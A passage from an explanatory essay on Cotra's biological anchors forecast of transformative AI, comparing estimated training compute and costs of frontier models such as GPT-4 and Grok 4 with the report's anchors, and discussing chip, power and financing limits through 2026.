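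There are also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can judge an action by its likely results and reward it at once, as parents reward children for brushing their teeth. A long decision often consists of short steps of reasoning, which a model can learn separately and then combine. Some long tasks need only a simple strategy on top of complicated short-term skills. OpenAI's program for the game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although matches last about 20. It beat human players because its fast, precise fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

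Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If 1 percent of the training examples must last a year each, the average is over three days, well inside the medium range. Cotra also tried a model in which a fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take decades. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent.

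Several researchers told her that predicting what comes next, which gives feedback almost continuously, might account for most of the training compute. She began by leaning towards long horizons and finished very uncertain. The later essay *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests treating each phase of training separately. In a language model's pre-training, the horizon is a single token (a word or piece of a word), while reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably has a longer one. The approach was untested. It fits how developers train language models better than one horizon for the whole run, but it doesn't settle how much of the total compute the phases with longer horizons will eventually take up.

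### The genome

Evolution selected genomes rather than individual synapse strengths, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. For the genome anchor, Cotra therefore kept the brain-sized computation of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and horizons of 1 to 32 years, but reduced the number of parameters to 7.5e8, one for each byte. With so few parameters, the model needs far fewer training examples, and the median estimate is about 3e33 FLOP.

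Taken literally, the genome anchor would require a network whose parameters each take part in millions of operations per second, compared with at most about a thousand in ordinary designs. Researchers would have to discover something like the process by which genes build a brain. Cotra thought it more plausible to treat the genome as a clue to how much a model has to learn over long horizons, with an ordinary network learning the rest over short ones.

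She was sceptical even of that version, because a mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. If genome size determined the compute needed, the video-game learner would have required only about 3e23 FLOP, which would cost less than $3 million at her price. Researchers had been trying to build systems that learned this way, and by 2020 they had not succeeded. She considered that failure substantial evidence at a cost of $3 million, though it was weak evidence at $200 million.

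### The efficient-markets cut

Some of the six distributions extended down to amounts of compute that companies could already buy. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train. If 10 or 100 times as much compute had been enough to train a transformative model, the profits would have been enormous, and Cotra thought some company would have built one, or at least something with a large economic effect.

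She therefore removed all probability below 1e23 FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, and reduced it between 1e23 and 1e27. The reduction shrank steadily with each factor of ten, so a requirement of 1e25 kept roughly half its original probability, and she left values above 1e27 unchanged. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime distribution and moved its median from 1e27 to about 1e28. It also removed about 10 percent of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5 percent of each of the others.

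The argument is strongest below 1e23 FLOP, where companies had trained models and seen the results. No one had trained a model with more compute than that, so the absence of a transformative model above 1e23 FLOP showed only that investors had not expected one, and they might have been wrong or never have considered it. Cotra therefore made the evidence weaker at higher values, but the argument does not establish how fast it should weaken or why it should stop at 1e27 FLOP.

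The cut also applies only to 2020 algorithms. She expected better algorithms to lower the requirements, and wrote that they might even drop below 1e23 in later years. So the cut is an argument that nobody in 2020 had a method that could produce AGI with the compute of a human lifetime, which is consistent with the claim that some undiscovered method could.

### Medians and weights

Each weight is the probability that an anchor describes the smallest amount of compute that would be enough.

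| Anchor | What it starts from | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 1e27 (1e28 after the cut) | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, one parameter per byte of genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
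| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The table uses the numbers from the text of Cotra's July 2020 draft. Epoch AI's 2022 guide gives slightly different numbers for some rows, including 15 percent for the short horizon and 20 percent for the long one.

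She started with the largest anchor, putting the chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough at 90 percent. She could imagine someone defending 75 percent, but not 50 percent or less. For the long-horizon anchor's compute or less, she chose 80 percent and thought a sceptic might reasonably say one in three, which would lead to very different forecasts. She then gave the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors 35 percent between them and the medium-horizon anchor 30 percent, because she thought shortcuts would probably reduce a naive horizon of months to hours or days. The long-horizon and evolution anchors got the rest of the 90 percent.

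Cotra acknowledges that the weights are judgments. Marius Hobbhahn would cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3 percent because evolutionary search is so inefficient. Biology contributes less to the result than the name "biological anchors" suggests. For the neural network anchors, which carry 65 percent of her probability, biology provides the brain's computing speed and a loose argument about generation times, while the data requirement comes from machine learning.

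### A central figure in later work

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defended the report but agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He valued the method for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, for which Cotra had written the report, so he was not a neutral judge, but the table supports his view, since the anchors that received weight span 13 or 14 orders of magnitude.

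In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of the effects of AI automation, Epoch AI sets the training requirement for AGI at a single default value of 1e36.5 effective FLOP (about 3e36), which it describes as a rough central estimate from Cotra's report. This is higher than the medians of four of her six anchors. The average of the exponents in the table, weighted by her probabilities, is about 34.6, nearly two orders of magnitude lower. Part of the difference may be reasonable, because AGI in *GATE* means automating every task in the economy, and transformative AI might fall short of that.

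Users of *GATE* can change the requirement, but only between 1e33 and 1e41. The lifetime and short-horizon medians, which together had a quarter of Cotra's weight, lie below that range. Someone who believes that a brain's lifetime of computation is nearly enough, and that better algorithms will close the gap, would have to enter that belief as faster algorithmic progress towards a distant target rather than as a lower training requirement. The largest training run in the model's starting conditions, for the beginning of 2025, is 5e25 FLOP, almost 11 orders of magnitude below the default requirement.

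## The largest training runs compared with the anchors

Most leading developers no longer publish how much compute their training runs use, so comparing those runs with the anchors depends on estimates. Outsiders base these on what a company discloses, what leaks, or how well the finished model performs. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had taken at least 1e25 FLOP to train. It labels its estimates high-precision, low-precision or speculative.

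### Parameters times tokens

When a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, the calculation takes one line:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

As a network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

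6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

Epoch AI gives the same figure and rates it high-precision. The formula should count only the parameters used on each token, which in "mixture-of-experts" models are a fraction of the total. If a model uses one parameter in eight, entering the total parameter count makes the run look eight times too large.

### Chips times time

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or of its training data. For a model like that, outsiders start from the hardware:

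training FLOP = chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

According to Transformer, leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 95 days at peak speed would yield about 6.4e25 FLOP. If utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average, was one third, the total would be 2.1e25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate. At 25 percent utilisation it would be 1.6e25, and at 45 percent 2.9e25.

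The precision of the arithmetic is another source of uncertainty. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If 100,000 of them run for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, they perform 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit or 6e26 in 8-bit. An estimate based on the exact number of chips and the exact dates can therefore still be wrong by a factor of two if the precision is unknown.

### Guessing from performance

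For some models, outsiders know neither the data nor the hardware. Epoch AI then fits a curve relating compute to benchmark scores for models whose compute it knows, and uses the curve to estimate the other model's compute from its scores. It tested the method by hiding known values and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which also use a lot of compute while answering.

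Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may be too low by a factor of about three. It lists the model at 6.4e25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. But Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company had to train across several clusters and was aiming for "another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, the run took about 2e26 FLOP.

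Developers occasionally hint at how much compute they used. In a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From such remarks about cost, Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 1.1e25 and 1e26 FLOP. This wide range is still useful for comparisons with the anchors, where the gaps are usually much larger.

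### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3e23 | Published parameters and tokens |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5e24 | Published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2e25 | Leaked chip numbers and dates |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | Company statements, hardware and training time |
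| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5e26 | Scaled up from Grok 3 using vague company statements |

The first two figures come from the parameter formula. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. The largest runs therefore passed the raw lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP in about 2022.

Training compute grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or a little over fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, which covers many more models, puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year.

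Grok 3 and Grok 4 are too close in estimated training compute to rank with confidence. Transformer reports that some observers credit xAI with a run of 1e27 FLOP, a claim it calls dubious, while other estimates are closer to 1e26. The 5e26 figure could therefore be too low by a factor of two or too high by a factor of five.

The biggest runs have not always produced the best models, either. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly beat its rivals.

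### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 took about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. OpenAI has published no figure for either model, so Epoch AI inferred this from the methods and hardware OpenAI had.

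Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training. Around September 2024 they began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Much of this training is reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, and the developer strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that the new methods could match the old performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. A run that once needed 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training could then use 10 and 1, reducing the total from 101 units to 11.

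OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. That would have required more experiments and more good practice problems, and OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models kept beating its own at coding. It was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. A run of 1e27 FLOP, roughly what the old pattern implied, would have used around half of those for three months. By one estimate, OpenAI was already using 44 percent of its compute to answer users.

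Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which covers experiments as well as final runs, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to projections that Epoch AI uses.

### What reinforcement learning does to the count

Pre-training tokens all come from a data set whose size the developer may disclose, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes most of the tokens itself. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6 more, but the developer may discard many of the model's attempts without training on them. To estimate the compute, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many the developer kept.

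The hardware method is also less reliable for runs with a lot of reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model generates answers one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. A chip therefore usually performs fewer FLOP in an hour of reinforcement learning than in an hour of pre-training. Grok 4 had a large reinforcement learning stage, so its chip-hours are a poorer guide to its FLOP than GPT-4's were.

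It isn't always clear which compute to count as part of a training run. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the large model's training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled this out for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saying its training had not involved "a larger or more expensive model", but few developers are so specific. Several models may also share one pre-training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because R1 is V3 with more post-training.

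These problems mattered little while post-training was 1 percent of total training compute. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent in eight months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the whole compute budget.

### The missing figures for 2026

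In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Its trends dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives no compute figure for any 2026 model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series of short analyses includes capability scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, but its entries from September to mid-November don't estimate training compute for any 2026 model.

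The remaining estimates are guesses based on hardware. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates from Anthropic's overall compute supply that training Mythos took around 1e27 FLOP. The essay notes that this is about what Epoch AI's long-run trend would predict, and that reliable estimates for recent models are lacking. According to a SpaceX share-offering document quoted by Willison (2026), xAI's next model, Grok 5, was in training at the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis.

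A run of that size was possible by then. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated in August 2026 that the site had the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s. Grok 4's training took an estimated 246 million H100-hours to perform 5e26 FLOP, or about 2e18 FLOP per H100-hour. At that rate, the whole site could perform 1e27 FLOP in under three weeks. Grok 4 is the largest run with a usable compute estimate, though it may well no longer be the largest overall.

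### The run against each anchor

| Comparison figure | FLOP | Grok 4's 5e26 is | First known run to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lifetime figure, brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e24 | 500 times as large | PaLM, 2022 |
| Raw lifetime figure, brain at 1e17 FLOP/s | 1e26 | 5 times as large | Grok 3, 2025 |
| Adjusted lifetime anchor | 1e27 | one half | None |
| Adjusted lifetime anchor after the efficient-markets cut | 1e28 | 1/20 | None |
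| Short horizon | 1e31 | 1/20,000 | None |
| Genome | 3e33 | 1 in 6 million | None |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 1 in 60 million | None |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 1 in 200 billion | None |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 1 in 200 trillion | None |

The figures below the first two rows are Cotra's medians. Grok 4's training compute exceeds the raw lifetime figure even if the brain runs at the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. It would fall short if the brain needed 1e21 FLOP/s, because 32 years at that speed comes to 1e30 FLOP, but Carlsmith gave less than a 10 percent chance that the brain needs more than 1e21 FLOP/s.

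The adjusted lifetime anchor is the only one of her six whose median is within an order of magnitude of the Grok 4 run. It is also the row most sensitive to errors in the Grok 4 estimate. If the true figure were 1e26, the run would be a tenth of that median, and if it were 1e27, the two would be equal. No plausible error would bring Grok 4 close to the neural-network anchors or to the evolution anchor, which is higher still.

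People often confuse the raw and adjusted lifetime figures, which changes the conclusion. For example, an explainer from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, presents 1e27 FLOP as the result of multiplying the brain's speed by a lifetime. That would mean the largest known training run used half as much computation as a growing brain, but on the central estimate it used 500 times as much.

### What the absence of transformative AI rules out

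A training run that used half the compute of the adjusted lifetime median has not transformed the economy. This rules out some of the lifetime distribution, but less than half.

A little under half of Cotra's original distribution for the lifetime anchor lies below 5e26 FLOP. Her efficient-markets cut had already removed about 30 percent of the distribution, nearly all of it below that level. Of the remaining 70 percentage points, perhaps 16 to 18 lie below 5e26, so Grok 4's failure removes roughly a quarter of the remaining probability. Since the lifetime anchor had only 5 percent of her total weight, that is a little over one percentage point of the whole forecast, plus something from the lower tails of the other anchors.

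Removing even a quarter assumes that the run was a fair test of everything 5e26 FLOP could do. Cotra's estimates allow for years of design work and unlimited data, while Grok 4 was one company's attempt with one recipe. Giving the failure half weight would remove about an eighth. But xAI had better algorithms than those of 2020, so by Cotra's measure the run was larger than 5e26 FLOP and rules out more.

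No run has tested the literal lifetime hypothesis, that a machine could learn about as much as a person from about as much experience. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 52 times as many tokens as GPT-3, or more than 5,000 lifetimes of text. Developers have matched the brain's total computation by using far more data to train networks that learn less from each example, and their results provide little evidence about a learner that needed only one lifetime of data.

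The conclusion also depends on what counts as success. Cotra's definition requires economic growth to speed up about tenfold. In November 2026 Grok 4 had been out for 16 months, which is too short for even a very capable system to measurably affect growth. Her "virtual human" that could replace a remote worker is a quicker test, but Grok 4 fails that too.

A looser definition of transformative AI could reverse the result. In 2020, Cotra expected that networks trained with quick feedback could take over more than 5 percent of paid work, or make it much more efficient. Her examples included customer service calls, routine code and finding citations. She did not consider this transformative. Someone who did could argue that today's models are already transformative, in which case 5e26 FLOP was enough and the run supports the lifetime anchor.

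*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 follow-up essay on Astral Codex Ten, goes further and concludes that the short-horizon, or "seconds", anchor is ruled out. It cites a finding from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, that they can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the delay before feedback in training, not the length of the tasks a model can do afterwards. Her short-horizon anchor is a claim about what would happen with roughly 1e31 FLOP, and no known training run has used even a thousandth of that.

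### When the next powers of ten would arrive

If the largest run grows from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025 at a steady rate, the next three powers of ten arrive on these dates:

| Growth per year | 1e27 | 1e28 | 1e29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (trend since 2020) | December 2025 | May 2027 | October 2028 |
| 3.6 times (the same trend without longer runs) | January 2026 | November 2027 | autumn 2029 |
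| 2.5 times (growth in new chip capacity) | April 2026 | October 2028 | April 2031 |

Training runs would reach 1e29 in May 2029 with fourfold growth or in June 2028 with sixfold growth, the two ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval. All three dates for 1e27 have passed without a confirmed run of that size, perhaps only because developers no longer disclose enough to confirm one. But You told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a pre-training run of 1e27 until 2027, so growth may also have slowed.

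Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer runs. Epoch AI finds that the duration of the largest language-model runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, beyond a certain length a developer would do better to start later with better ones and overtake the earlier run. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Grok 4's run took about 100 days if xAI used 100,000 chips throughout, so extending it to nine months would raise its total compute only 2.7-fold. After that, all growth has to come from more or faster chips.

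New chip capacity is growing more slowly than training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would take a growing share of the world's chips. That could continue for a while. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, which is 20 times the hardware behind Grok 4. But developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, and a giant run leaves fewer for both as long as it lasts.

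A training run of 1e28 FLOP already looks feasible. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the site got as much training compute from each chip-hour as Grok 4's training did, the run would take all of its chips four and a half months. The site would have to stop serving its other users, who include Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough compute for over 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, a 1e28 FLOP run would take a little over two months.

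Power becomes a serious obstacle at 1e29 FLOP. Even over nine months, the run would need about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 6 gigawatts before cooling at Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could supply about half of that computing capacity. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity for a run in late 2028 would have to be under construction already. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed. A developer could also spread the run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, though the run would be less efficient.

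In the median scenario of its 2025 projection, Epoch AI assumed that training compute would grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030, then slow as power and chip production fell behind. Starting from Grok 4, that would put the largest run at about 5e29 FLOP at the start of 2030. In its conservative scenario, investors are disappointed by progress and build no more clusters after finishing those already under construction. Through bigger runs alone, training compute would reach the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP in about September 2031 if it grew fivefold a year, and in 2036 if it grew only as fast as the supply of new chips.

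## What training runs of this size cost

By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 cost about half a billion dollars. Outsiders reach figures like this by turning FLOP into hours of chip time and multiplying by the price of an hour:

cost = training FLOP ÷ useful FLOP/s per chip ÷ 3,600 × price per chip-hour

Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and does 4e14 useful FLOP/s, which is its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic times a utilisation of about 40 percent. A training run of 1e24 FLOP then takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or 694,000 chip-hours, and costs about $1.4 million. Cost rises in proportion to FLOP, so 5e26 FLOP costs about $0.7 billion, 1e27 about $1.4 billion and 1e31 about $14 trillion.

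Grok 4 seems to have been a little cheaper than that. Epoch AI priced Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours at $1.90 to $2.20 each, for a median total cost of $490 million. If the run took 5e26 FLOP, each chip averaged about 5.6e14 useful FLOP/s, and 1e24 FLOP cost just under $1 million. The higher speed may mean xAI did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, or that the FLOP estimate is too high.

Newer chips should have lowered the price since then. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the price of 1e24 FLOP would have fallen to about $0.6 million in the 16 months after Grok 4's release, if chip owners passed the whole saving on to customers. They may not have while chips were scarce, so a reasonable range for late 2026 is $0.6 million to $1.4 million per 1e24 FLOP.

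Cotra estimated the cost of the same amount of computation at about $10 million in 2019, so the price has fallen by a factor of 7 to 17. Based on Grok 4's price, it fell about tenfold in six years, which means a dollar bought 47 percent more computation each year.

These prices apply only to algorithms that run efficiently on the chips. If a program with connections as sparse as a brain's reached only 1 percent of an H100's peak speed, 1e24 FLOP would cost about $56 million. So even a method that needed no more computation than a brain could cost many times the standard price until someone designed hardware for it.

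### Why one model has several prices

A developer that owns its chips still has them when a training run ends. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore charged each run only for the value its hardware lost in the meantime, plus electricity. They assumed that a chip loses about 28 percent of its value each year as better ones come out. Their approximation for the hardware is:

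amortised cost ≈ value of a chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, or $32,000 for each of the 25,000 chips in the leaked data. Chips lose value at a continuous rate of about 32% a year, so after two years on the market each would be worth about $17,000. A 95-day run on all of them uses 6,500 chip-years, during which the hardware loses about $35 million in value at the same rate. Electricity adds a few million dollars, which brings the total close to the published estimate of $40 million.

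They also estimated the cost of training runs using cloud rental prices for the same chips, and these estimates were about twice as high on average. At that ratio, GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million to train. They expect public rental prices to overstate the cost for leading developers, who usually own their hardware or negotiate private deals.

Both methods cover only the final run. The developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. Cottier and colleagues assumed that these raise total compute to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, which brings their estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million. They based the multiplier largely on evidence from other models, including GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B, so the $90 million isn't a measurement of OpenAI's spending on experiments.

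Staff are another large expense. Across four models, Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development cost, including equity, and computing hardware for 47 to 64 percent. If the $90 million was 47 to 64 percent of GPT-4's development cost, the total was between $140 million and $190 million. The staff estimate is rough because Cottier and colleagues had to guess what share of their time each of OpenAI's 284 listed contributors had spent on the model. Their median guess was 20 percent.

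For Grok 4, Epoch AI also calculated how much value the hardware lost during the run and added the price of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total again came to $490 million. This suggests that the hourly price is about right, but it doesn't confirm the number of hours, because both calculations use the same 246 million hours.

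Buying the hardware costs far more than using it for one run. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has a capital cost of $35 billion and the computing capacity of 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, a site with 100,000 H100s, the number xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4, would cost about $5 billion.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
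|---|---|---|
| Value lost by the hardware in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million | $490 million |
| Final run at rental prices | about $80 million | $490 million |
| Whole development, including staff | $140–190 million | no estimate |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million | about $5 billion, including the building |

People who agree on what OpenAI did can therefore put the cost of GPT-4 at either $40 million or $800 million, a factor of 20. The first row is the most useful for comparing runs, though it leaves out the cost of the data-centre building and of acquiring data.

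The cost also depends on who makes the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million on the first row's measure. That is less than GPT-4, although Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much training compute. Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. It has never sold the chips it used for Gemini Ultra, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues instead used a middle value between the probable manufacturing cost and the likely price of a comparable Nvidia chip.

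### What developers have said

Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" but did not specify which expenses that included. This figure can't be used to check the cost formula, because Epoch AI used it to estimate the model's compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a better check. Dario Amodei said that it also cost a few tens of millions, and Epoch AI estimated its compute at 3.6e25 FLOP from benchmark scores, without using the price. The run would cost $35 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP and about $70 million at GPT-4's amortised price. Both figures are consistent with Amodei's statement.

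Amodei's forecasts were higher. In an April 2024 interview that Cottier and colleagues cite, he expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the following two years. No known run from 2024 cost close to $1 billion. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, would have cost under $400 million at GPT-4's price per FLOP, even with the higher compute estimate of 2e26 FLOP. Amodei may have been counting more than the final run. His forecast also outpaced the historical trend. Cottier and colleagues found that amortised costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would bring the most expensive publicly announced model to about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

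Grok 4 was ahead of that trend. The increase from $40 million in March 2023 to $490 million in July 2025 is almost threefold a year, and Epoch AI's dashboard now shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. If Claude Mythos Preview took 1e27 FLOP, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses, it cost around $1 billion, which Amodei expected training runs to reach about two years earlier.

DeepSeek-V3 is at the other extreme. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said the model cost about $6 million to train. Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, a graphic comparing training costs, notes that the figure is disputed. DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours of its official training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This leaves out earlier research and trial runs, staff, and the purchase of the chips. Applying the multipliers and cost shares that Cottier and colleagues used for American models would raise the total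 to between $10 million and $50 million. That is still cheap for a leading model, but it is not comparable with the $800 million for GPT-4's hardware, because that figure includes years of use after the run.

The $6 cost figure for s1, a reasoning model from Stanford and the University of Washington, is even narrower. It covers only the short extra training that the researchers gave a model another developer had already trained.

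### Accounts from 2026

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to publish its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, and up to $640 million to free public access.

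That breakdown puts an upper limit on the cost of a training run, though it doesn't give the cost of any particular one. Anthropic spent less than $6.6 billion in the half-year on compute that wasn't used to serve customers, so it could not have completed a $10 billion run in those six months. Even if the entire $5.93 billion had gone to one model, it would have bought only 4e27 to 1e28 FLOP at late-2026 prices. The actual run must have been smaller, since the same money also paid for experiments.

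Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A $10 billion run, as in Amodei's second forecast, would take a fifth of that, so OpenAI could afford one, though nobody has confirmed a run of that size.

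Large training runs have become easier to afford as AI companies' revenue has grown. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. A $1 billion run would have equaled about 86 percent of its revenue in the first period and 6 percent in the second.

### The data centre behind the run

If its chips worked at the rate Grok 4's did, New Carlisle could perform 1e27 FLOP in 29 days. If Amazon spread the $35 billion capital cost over five years and spent another $1 billion a year on running the site, those 29 days would cost about $640 million. This matches the low end of the rental range, but it assumes the site is in use for the other 59 months. A developer that built the site for a single run and never used the chips again would pay more than 50 times as much.

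Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. Because operating a data centre costs much less than building it, a company that has built one has a strong reason to keep using it to train models and serve customers, even if progress is disappointing.

A nine-month run of 1e29 FLOP needs 7.5 million H100-equivalents. Building data centres for them would cost at least $230 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, or $375 billion at New Carlisle's price per chip. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise expected a 2e29 FLOP run in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He concluded that almost no company could afford it, and suggested that the United States and its allies could carry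 out such runs in partnership with industry.

Private companies have since committed more money than that. Anthropic alone has signed compute contracts worth about $800 billion, running until 2036, by Tom's Hardware's count. It can withdraw from some of them. Once the capacity is delivered, the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice the company's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the accounts in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

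Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of compute. Anthropic is a favourable case, though, because few companies have ever increased their revenue 14-fold in a year. The companies that build most of the data centres are under more financial strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same pace.

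### Who could pay for each anchor

The table shows what the raw lifetime figure and the medians of Cotra's anchors would cost at $0.6 million to $1.4 million per 1e24 FLOP.

| Comparison figure | FLOP | Cost at late-2026 prices | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lifetime figure | 1e24 | $0.6–1.4 million | A small company or a university |
| Adjusted lifetime anchor | 1e27 | $0.6–1.4 billion | A leading AI company |
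| Adjusted lifetime anchor after the efficient-markets cut | 1e28 | $6–14 billion | A few of the richest companies |
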